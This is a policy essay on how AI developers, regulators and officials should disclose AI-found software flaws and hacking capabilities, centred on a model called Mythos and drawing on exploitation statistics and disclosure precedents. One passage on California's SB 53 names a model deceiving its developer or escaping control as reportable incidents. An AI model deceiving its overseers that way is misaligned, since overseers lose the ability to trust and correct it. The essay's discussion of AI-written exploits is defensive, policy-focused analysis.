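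Al-Qaeda's interest led to a project but no attack. The project began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the US-led coalition entered Afghanistan in October 2001. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the project "sophisticated". That is hard to accept given the tiny budget and the missing strain, although a US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated.

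Al-Qaeda had the idea but lacked the skill to carry it out. An AI model could supply that skill, so the attention hazard depends heavily on who can use the model. Announcing such an ability is much riskier when anyone can download the model than when access is restricted, as with Mythos.

Zawahiri was struck by the claim that such weapons were easy to make, so announcers should be especially careful with statements about how easy an attack is. One example is Anthropic's story about engineers with no security training who had a working exploit by morning. The story is also among the most useful facts for defenders, because they learn from it that many more people may soon be able to attack. It was safer to tell in April 2026, when access to the model was restricted, than it would be once similar models are widely available.

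### What happens after someone publishes a flaw

The effect of publishing a specific flaw is easier to measure. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to check whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had appeared on any computer before those flaws became public. It found 18 zero-days that attackers had used between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

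Attackers had used these flaws secretly for 312 days on average. During that time, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. The researchers think this was mainly because many other criminals copied working exploits.

The figure is for the largest increase, and it measures attacks rather than successful break-ins. Disclosure also let software makers issue patches and antivirus companies block the attacks. The 18 flaws were also unusual because a working exploit for each was already in circulation when the flaw became public. Criminals would have no such exploit to copy for a flaw that only an AI developer knows about, so attacks on it might grow more slowly after disclosure. But before disclosure, victims of the 18 flaws had gone undefended for most of a year.

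Recent figures suggest that attackers move quickly once a serious flaw is public. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, an average of three days after disclosure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a much longer delay in VulnCheck's data, with a median of 80 days for 495 flaws, down from 120 days in 2025. The figures probably differ because VulnCheck counts flaws of every severity, including old ones that attackers have only just started to exploit. A hospital should plan around the three-day figure for a serious flaw in a system that anyone on the internet can reach.

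On November 8, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, and set up decoy systems to watch for attackers. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. This shows that a few attackers were following the announcements closely, though not how many clinics suffered break-ins.

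Silence would not have prevented all of these attacks. Among the 495 flaws in Garrity's count, attackers had exploited 23 percent on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck (2026) reports a higher share for the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025, 56 percent of which first came to light because attackers were already using them. In such cases the attackers have little left to learn, and publication mainly helps people they haven't attacked yet.

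### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers ignore most published flaws. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled about 1.4 percent of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck, the source of that count, says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

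Defenders can face more dangerous flaws even when the percentage that attackers exploit is low or falling. Published flaws rose by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while exploited flaws rose by 10 percent, so the exploited share fell by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 = 0.76). If 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws turn out to be exploitable in practice, there are 1,400 exploitable flaws that nobody can identify in advance.

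The percentage also depends on how people count. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws to its list that year because attackers also began using older ones, and counting those gives about 2 percent. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate a percentage because the number of published flaws has grown partly as a result of more organisations gaining the right to register them.

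The number of exploited flaws is more informative than the share, as in Mosk's study of the firms with early access to Mythos. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. They used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, so these flaws were no more attractive than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is less reassuring. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Garrity warns that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the 2026 figures will rise.

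The public can learn little about danger from a total such as "10,000 serious flaws". Publishing details that make one flaw easy to exploit could do more harm than announcing thousands of flaws without saying where they are.

### Deadlines

Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline because a maintainer could otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years while people kept trusting the software. The usual period is 90 days. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of each flaw they had kept secret within 135 days of reporting it, which is the usual 90 days plus another 45. For a flaw reported on April 7, the day of the Mythos announcement, the first 90 days ended on July 6 and the 135 days on August 20. The extra 45 days can cover a late patch or give users time to install one.

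How long it is safe to wait depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. For example, if other people have a 5 percent chance of finding it in a year, they have about a 2 percent chance of finding it within 135 days. If AI raises the yearly chance to 50 percent, the 135-day chance rises to about 23 percent. AI could therefore make the traditional deadlines too long to keep users safe and also too short for maintainers, who have more to fix.

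By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The company had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers, who had patched 97. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. The deadline runs from the date of the report, so it has not started for these flaws.

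Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. A volunteer who works at that speed, fixes one flaw at a time and receives 20 reports on the same day would have fixed six flaws after 90 days and nine after 135. If the finder then published everything, attackers would learn of 11 unpatched flaws. The finder could instead send one report every two weeks, but the volunteer would not hear about the last flaw for 38 weeks.

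A finder can make the maintainer's job easier by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and sending a proposed patch with each report. Meserole notes that AI agents can increasingly write and test patches. The maintainer still has to check each patch, since a bad one can break the software for everyone who installs it.

A finder who gives a maintainer more time should announce the extension. Garrity criticised Anthropic because more than 150 of its findings had passed their deadlines by the middle of the year without any update to its public list. Anthropic may often have been right to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but when a deadline passes without explanation, maintainers have less reason to take the next one seriously. Anthropic could have published how many deadlines it had extended and why, without identifying any of the software.

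### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A skilled reader can work out what flaw a software patch fixes by looking at which lines of code it changes. With open-source software, anyone can read those changes, sometimes before the finished update reaches users.

AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos could write exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet patched by many users. Capable attackers can therefore use a released patch to find the flaw, even if the accompanying notice is vague. Withholding the method still slows down less skilled attackers, but users are safe only once they install the patch. The maintainer can help by making installation automatic and by not releasing the patch on the evening before a public holiday.

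### HAWK

Anthropic published everything in the case of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that nobody had deployed, and it was probably right to do so. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or made a program, and HAWK's designers wanted it to resist future quantum computers. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that NIST, the US standards agency, was still evaluating in May.

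Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos, working with one researcher, found a faster way to attack the HAWK scheme. The company told HAWK's designers in June and published the full method, with demonstration code, on July 28. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

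The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) put the gap at about 17 hours but cautioned that the figure does not show how long anyone took to evaluate the attack. The designers had known about the attack for weeks.

Publication did little harm because no bank or website relied on HAWK, so attackers had nothing to break into. It also helped other researchers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that anyone can run the code and check that it works. The attack might not have stayed secret for long anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, though possibly by using Anthropic's paper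 as a guide.

The sentence in Anthropic's post that is most useful to attackers may be one with no technical detail. The company wrote that many ciphers protecting modern systems have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that AI models will soon find. Unlike the HAWK code, that statement points attackers towards systems in use, but cryptographers already knew it, so the added risk is probably small.

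The decision would have been much harder if Mythos had broken a cipher that people use. The same post describes an improved attack on AES, which protects data almost everywhere, but the attack works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. If a model broke the full version, no single patch could replace AES in every bank, phone and payment card, and attackers could use the method until it was replaced. Anthropic asked how researchers should respond to such a discovery and left the answer to academics, governments and industry.

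### Choosing what to publish

A detail is worth publishing if it lets defenders do something they otherwise couldn't, and if attackers would gain little from it or would soon discover it anyway. The table applies this test to common situations, assuming the developer controls who can use the model. If anyone can download the model, attackers can search for the same flaws themselves, so the waiting periods should be shorter.

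| Who uses the software | State of the fix | That the capability exists | Kinds of system affected | Where the flaw lies | How to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, as with HAWK | Not needed before publication | Publish | Publish | Publish after telling the designers | Publish, so that others can check it |
| A few organisations, all easy to contact | No patch yet | Publish | Describe broadly | Tell the maintainer; tell users how to protect themselves | Tell only the maintainer |
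| Many people | No patch yet, no known attacks | Publish | Describe broadly | Tell only the maintainer until a patch or the deadline | Tell only the maintainer |
| Many people | No patch yet, attacks under way | Publish | Publish | Name the product and any temporary protection | Withhold |
| Many people | Deadline passed without a patch | Publish | Publish | Name the product and any temporary protection, or announce an extension | Withhold |
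| Many people | Patch available, few have installed it | Publish | Publish | Name the product and the fixed version | Withhold for a stated period |
| Many people | Patch available, most have installed it | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish what researchers need, but no ready-made attack tool |
| Almost everyone, as with AES | Replacement would take years | Publish | Name the system only if users can begin replacing it | Tell those who can design and install a replacement | Withhold during the replacement |

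## Deciding whom to tell first and when to go public

Once a developer knows what it is willing to publish, it has to decide whom to tell first. It can ask maintainers to fix the flaws and say little to anyone else, or it can tell everyone on the same day. It can also brief selected defenders before going public, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

### Fixing quietly

Software companies quietly fix flaws every week through routine updates, which most customers install without learning what was wrong. An AI developer could handle the flaws its model finds the same way. If it alone has such a model and doesn't plan to sell it, it could report the flaws privately to maintainers, who would fix one after another. This wouldn't give criminals a new reason to look for the flaws or bank customers a new reason to worry.

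Secrecy works better for individual flaws than for the capability itself. If a company keeps the capability secret, the next company to build a similar model can still find other flaws, and hospitals will have had no warning to speed up their patching. The secret may not last anyway. Fortune, for example, had details of Mythos in March, before Anthropic announced the model.

Quiet handling also depends on the good faith of whoever keeps the secret. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used the stolen exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

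### Telling everyone on the same day

If a developer tells everyone at once, a rural hospital hears as early as JPMorgan. Nobody can leak the news or sell shares based on a private briefing. Some security researchers have favoured this approach, which they call full disclosure, since the 1990s. Their main reason was that companies often ignored privately reported flaws until the public heard about them.

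Telling everyone on the same day where the unpatched flaws are would be reckless, but telling everyone at once that the capability exists is a serious option. It would still cause confusion. Customers would call their banks and reach staff who knew no more than they did, and maintainers would get questions about reports they had not yet received.

### Briefing some defenders first

Briefing defenders privately gives them time to fix a flaw before attackers start looking for it. In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. Engineers from several companies met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters in March and released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. A security firm posted them after 13 days, and working exploits followed within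 days, but by then users could install a patch.

The disclosure of the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which more companies kept secret for longer, went less well. Google researchers told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. The companies planned to announce them on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes in public Linux code, and the news came out six days early. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese firms Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel replied that it had meant to brief others before January 9. Smaller cloud companies, which had not been told, had to start work after the news came out.

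For an AI capability, a short private period followed by a public statement on a date set in advance is usually the better choice. Maintainers can keep receiving details of individual flaws after that date, under the disclosure deadlines discussed earlier.

### When caution becomes an excuse

Any argument that warnings do harm is useful to people with something to hide. A developer might claim to be keeping the public calm when it is protecting its share price or trying to avoid new rules. An intelligence agency might cite security when it wants to keep a flaw secret so it can exploit it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these claims are sincere, because the evidence they would need is also secret.

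General warnings lowered trust only slightly in the experiments described earlier, and nobody has documented a capability announcement causing a bank run. This suggests that fear of public alarm is a poor reason to delay an announcement for months. Waiting three weeks is reasonable if a maintainer needs that long to write a patch.

Anyone who delays an announcement should write down on the first day what repair the delay is for, who is doing it and when the delay ends. Someone the news would not embarrass, such as an outside director or an independent testing body, should have the authority to publish if that date passes without an announcement. A dishonest company could still invent a repair, but the software's maintainer could then deny that the repair was under way.

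### The order of notice

Each extra person who knows a secret can leak it, and the risk grows with time. Suppose every organisation that hears the news has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any given week, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995^(organisations × weeks)

Suppose each organisation told in advance has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking the news in any given week. If ten organisations know for three weeks, the chance of at least one leak is 14 percent. With 40 organisations it is 45 percent, and with 200 it is 95 percent. But if the developer tells those 200 only two days before the announcement, the chance is 25 percent. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, and some organisations keep secrets far better than others, but the calculation still supports telling a few people early and most people late.

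Software maintainers should hear first, because only they can write the patch. Many already handle secret flaws, so the risk of a leak is fairly low. But the law requires some to pass the news on. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so telling a Chinese maintainer may also mean telling the government. A finder can't avoid this if the flaw is in Chinese software, but it can wait to send the report until a proposed patch is ready.

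In the United States, a finder can also use Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for flaws that AI has found. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to vendors through an existing disclosure platform, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). This should help a maintainer who would otherwise get the same report from several companies using similar models.

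Operators of hospitals, power grids and banks come next. They can't fix flaws in Windows, but they can book staff, test their backups and shorten their patching schedules. To do this, they need to know what kinds of system are affected and when patches will arrive, but not where the flaws are. They also need enough time to do the work properly. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that patching "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed".

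Regulators can reach smaller firms that the developer has never heard of, and they will have to answer the public's questions. But a meeting can itself become news, as the one at the Treasury did in April. An official who calls bankers together should first write a short statement on why they are meeting, whether anyone knows of an attack, and what the banks are doing.

Foreign governments have much the same claim to a warning as domestic ones, since their hospitals run the same software. But each government that learns of an unpatched flaw could use it for spying. A developer can reduce that danger by telling foreign cyber security agencies about the capability and the planned dates, while sharing details of the flaws only with the software's maintainers.

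The public should hear last, but soon after everyone else. The timetable below is a suggestion for a developer whose most urgent patches need three weeks. Less urgent flaws would remain secret after the announcement.

| Who hears | When | What they receive | What should be ready in case of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Three weeks before | The flaw, the method and a proposed patch | Steps that users can take until the patch arrives |
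| Major infrastructure operators | One week before | Affected kinds of system, patch dates and practical steps | A short public statement and a list of people to call |
| Regulators | Five days before | The same facts, and who else knows them | Answers to customers' likely questions, such as who refunds stolen money |
| Foreign governments | Two days before | The capability, the patch dates and a contact | The same public statement, translated |
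| The public | On the day | The statement, with access limits and available fixes | Not applicable |

The developer should write the public statement before it makes the first call. If the news leaks, the developer can then publish the statement within the hour and at the same time tell everyone it has not yet contacted. If attackers start using one of the flaws, it should immediately tell users how to protect themselves.

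### Unequal access to Mythos

In April, most foreign governments and banks heard about Mythos much later than they would have under this timetable. They learned of it from the news, and then found that they could not use it to look for flaws in their own systems.

On April 16, Anthropic's UK head, Pip White, promised that British banks would get access to Mythos "in the next week," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), cited unnamed people who expected European banks to follow within days or weeks, once the company had completed security checks.

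*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) reports that in mid-July the head of one of Britain's largest banks said big British lenders still had no date for getting access to Mythos. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the government on AI, told Reuters that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK arms of American lenders. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) had said the opposite in May, that British banks had reportedly received the model in April. Rees's account is later and comes from a named person in the industry.

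The European Union had similar trouble. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by May 12 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms" and objected to the US government deciding which models Europeans could see. Her colleague Sandro Gozi concluded that Europe can't depend on foreign companies to find its weaknesses.

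Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have kept the group small because it wanted only the best outside testers and hoped to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He contrasted Britain's AI Security Institute, which had a record of testing models, with the EU's AI Office, which he called "an unknown quantity". That explains why a company might start with the British institute, but not why a large British bank should wait longer than an American one.

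Much of the delay came from Washington. Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Anthropic then offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, in late May. The two sides still had to agree on how to secure that access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. DW reported that Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

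Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September but did not have the newer version 5.1.

It is unclear how much this delay hurt Europeans. A London bank that runs Windows gets Microsoft's patches on the same day as a New York bank, so it benefits when Microsoft uses Mythos to find flaws. This doesn't help with software the bank wrote itself. By mid-May, OpenAI had also offered its own cyber model to European authorities and businesses. Firms without special access could still prepare. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo from April 15, advised all companies to patch faster, check their suppliers and limit who can reach each system, and noted that none of these measures was new.

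The disadvantage was still real, and officials had few ways to judge its size. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, therefore asked Anthropic to brief the board's members. The company agreed, according to CeFPro Connect's *AI Fears Grip Global Financial Regulators* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. The board's public account of its June 1 meeting mentions concern about powerful new models but not a briefing from Anthropic.

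Such a briefing is a good way to share a warning but not secrets, because the board's members include the United States, China and many other countries. Demonstrating unpatched flaws in banking software would reveal those flaws to governments that spy on one another. Anthropic could safely have explained what kinds of weakness the model finds, how fast it finds them and which precautions stop it.

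Bailey pressed the issue again in a letter to G20 finance ministers before their meeting on August 31. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) summarises the letter, in which he warned that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence across the whole market and asked authorities to support safe model releases "on a global basis".

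Developers should avoid promising dates that a government can overrule. A company that can't share its model abroad may still be able to scan foreign banks' software and send the banks the results, although export rules could limit that too.

### A written procedure for official meetings

The Treasury meeting raised a different problem for the invited banks, whose chief executives received a serious warning with no published record of what it was or what they had to do about it. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, proposes a remedy in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog.

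Shah argues that an unrecorded warning still has legal consequences. If one of the banks later suffers a serious break-in, shareholders could claim that its directors ignored a red flag, and directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable for doing so. Investors could argue that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive knew about. The Federal Trade Commission could call the bank's security unreasonable given what it had heard. In each case, lawyers would have to argue over people's memories of the meeting. Shah acknowledges that no court has decided whether such a warning counts as a red flag.

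He wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators to issue joint guidance with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The guidance would have four parts:

- Officials would call a meeting when a credible technical assessment shows a large jump in a model's hacking ability, someone has used that ability against software that supervised institutions run, and normal channels are inadequate. They could still call one in other circumstances.
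- The chief executives of the most important banks and other major financial firms would have to attend in person, along with leaders of major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies select.
- The agencies would send those attending a confidential written summary within a set time.
- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, record what it decided to do, and include the warning in its regular risk assessments.

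The written summary is the best part of the proposal, because the people who patch a bank's servers can't work well from a chief executive's memory of a meeting. Shah expects officials to object that written records can surface in lawsuits and restrict what they can do later. He replies that the meeting has already restricted them, because each bank's lawyers are now deciding for themselves what the warning required. His point about the lawyers is persuasive, but officials who know that a court may read the summary could write it so cautiously that it helps nobody.

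Other parts of Shah's plan need more work. Requiring chief executives to attend makes a meeting look like an emergency, and their arrival at the Treasury is hard to hide. Heads of security could do more with the information than chief executives could. Sending the summary to every board also adds people who could leak it. The plan requires no public disclosure, so officials could again have nothing ready to publish when news of a meeting leaks. It also wouldn't reach a small bank that isn't on the list.

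The agencies could fix much of this by writing a public version of the summary before the meeting and releasing it the same day or as soon as news leaks, and by sending the practical advice to every bank they supervise within a few days.

### When officials warn voters

Governments have had to decide several times whether to tell the public about foreign election interference, and their rules for making that decision have improved with practice.

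In 2016 the United States had no agreed threshold for going public. President Obama and his senior advisers decided case by case, while intelligence agencies assessed how confident they were that Russia was responsible. The Senate committee's main criticisms were delay and vagueness. The timing was also unlucky. On October 7, within about an hour of the statement that named Russia, the *Washington Post* published a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks began releasing emails from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. The warning got far less attention than it would have on a quiet day in September.

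The Trump administration published an outline of a formal notification framework in November 2019. Under the framework, intelligence and law enforcement officials first assess whether information about a foreign operation is credible. Senior leaders of the agencies then decide whether to tell the target, Congress, state officials or the public. The framework rules out partisan considerations. It sets no fixed level of harm for notification, so officials have to weigh the value of a warning against the risk of spreading the operation's message or exposing a secret source.

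This made warnings much faster. Iranian operators sent threatening emails to American voters on October 20, 2020, and officials held a press conference about them the next evening. In October 2024, a fake video showed someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, and federal agencies took about a day to attribute it to Russia.

The framework did not make people trust the speaker. At the 2020 press conference, John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, said the Iranian emails were meant to damage President Trump, and leading Democrats disputed this. Political appointees can also dismantle such a system. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force and announced cuts to the intelligence centre that ran the notification process.

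Canada lets civil servants decide whether to warn the public about threats to an election. Its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, introduced in 2019, applies during election campaigns. Five senior officials, including the head of the civil service and the prime minister's national security adviser, decide together whether one or more incidents threaten the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. If they agree that the threat exists, they inform the party leaders and then the public. The prime minister can't veto the announcement.

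The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021. In 2021, misleading stories about the Conservative candidate Kenny Chiu circulated on Chinese-language social media, and he lost his seat near Vancouver. Officials could not establish that Beijing had directed the stories, and even if they had, interference in one constituency was unlikely to meet the panel's threshold, which concerned the whole election. Critics argued that the threshold was too high to be useful. Morris Rosenberg, a former senior official who reviewed how the protocol worked in 2021, recommended studying whether the panel should be able to speak about less serious incidents.

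For the 2025 election, Canadian officials kept the high threshold but also briefed reporters every week. On April 7 they described a campaign about Prime Minister Mark Carney on the social media app WeChat. They linked the campaign to the Chinese government but said the panel did not consider it a threat to a free and fair election.

An AI developer or a regulator could copy this arrangement by publishing test results on a regular schedule, alarming or not, and reserving special statements and urgent meetings for results that require immediate action. Readers used to routine updates may also be less alarmed by any single one, though nobody seems to have tested this. The people who decide on a special statement should be named in advance and not include anyone whose pay depends on the company's share price.

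### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws about dangerous AI models, but none clearly requires a developer to report a hacking ability just because it turned up in a test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The deadline is shorter if people face an imminent risk of death or injury. The state can share the report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

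The definition of an incident covers four situations. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which leads to death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk causes actual harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

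Mythos hurt nobody and did not deceive Anthropic when it found thousands of flaws during testing, so the discovery does not appear to fit any of the four situations. It would become reportable if, for example, the model later carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage.

Another reporting channel in SB 53 comes closer. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill text in Sidley Austin's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The office must let them do so confidentially. A company that used a model like Mythos internally for weeks before announcing it might have to mention the model's hacking ability in such a summary. But summaries are normally due every three months, and they go to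 a state office, not to hospitals or software maintainers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, so a capability that a developer has only seen in a test would again probably not count. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That department also supervises banks and insurers, so it is well placed to warn them. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says the office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

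Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have annual independent audits. An auditor might notice that a company had found a dangerous capability and told nobody, but the audit could come many months too late to serve as a warning.

These laws therefore let developers choose when to reveal their test results. The legal minimum is also a poor guide to good practice. Even for a real incident, a hospital that waited 15 days for news could already be under attack, because attackers exploit serious flaws quickly.

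### Confidential reports to government

In 2024 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed closing this gap with a reporting system modelled on coordinated disclosure. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous dual-use capabilities, which can help or harm, to a central government office. The office would pass each report to the agencies best able to prepare defences.

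A US executive order issued in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The White House's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system in which developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision. Developers can then give federal agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

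The system gives officials time to prepare, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had little of that in April. But it also makes the NSA, which collects intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, one of the first to see a model that finds new ways to break in. The 30 days apply only to the model, so a developer can and should keep reporting flaws to maintainers while the government is testing.

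Secrecy makes the White House's framework for testing AI models hard to judge. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the test for covered models is classified and that the framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Customers can't learn which tests a model faced or what counted as a pass. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers measure and improve their own tools. In August, five Democratic senators called for a public framework and asked the administration to answer their questions within 30 days in an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

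The senators' demand for a public framework is reasonable. The government could keep the test questions secret but publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and what happens to the findings. It could also report each year how many dangerous capabilities developers had disclosed and how many days passed before agencies warned the people at risk. Attackers would learn almost nothing from those numbers, and the public could see whether confidential reports were leading to repairs.

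## Making the claim checkable

If a developer keeps a flaw secret so that attackers can't use it, nobody else can check that the flaw exists. A bank's security team can investigate a claim about a named program, but not a claim that a model has found thousands of flaws in unnamed programs. The developer also profits if people believe such a claim, because it makes the model sound worth paying for.

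Anthropic gave up sales when it decided not to release Mythos generally. This is only weak evidence that its claims about the model were true, because publicity about one model helps a company sell its other models and attract investors.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use the full version to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

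Headlines in February 2019 called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI was more careful, saying that its decision was an experiment and might be wrong. When no disaster followed, critics made GPT-2 the standard example of an AI company crying wolf, and they have cited it against later warnings. Anthropic is especially open to the comparison because two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked on GPT-2 and its announcement at OpenAI.

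OpenAI made an avoidable mistake with GPT-2 by never specifying how much misuse, by what date, would count for or against its warning, so both sides could later claim that events had proved them right. The lack of misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to delay the release, because the delay may have helped. Nobody seems to have measured how much the GPT-2 warning reduced belief in later ones.

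Claims about hacking are easier to settle than claims about fake news, because a flaw is either in the code or not, and anyone with the exploit can see whether it works. But the developer can't show the exploit until users have a patch.

### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets a developer prove later what it knew earlier. Suppose a locksmith discovers on April 7 that a popular lock opens when someone taps it in the right spot. She writes a report and runs it through a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of letters and digits. She publishes only the string, which serves as the report's fingerprint. In August, after the manufacturer has shipped replacement parts, she publishes the report. Anyone can run it through the same formula and check that the strings match.

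This works because nobody can feasibly work out the report from the string, or write a different report that produces the same string. Thieves learn nothing from the string in April, and the locksmith can't improve her report in July without being noticed, because changing even a comma would produce a completely different string.

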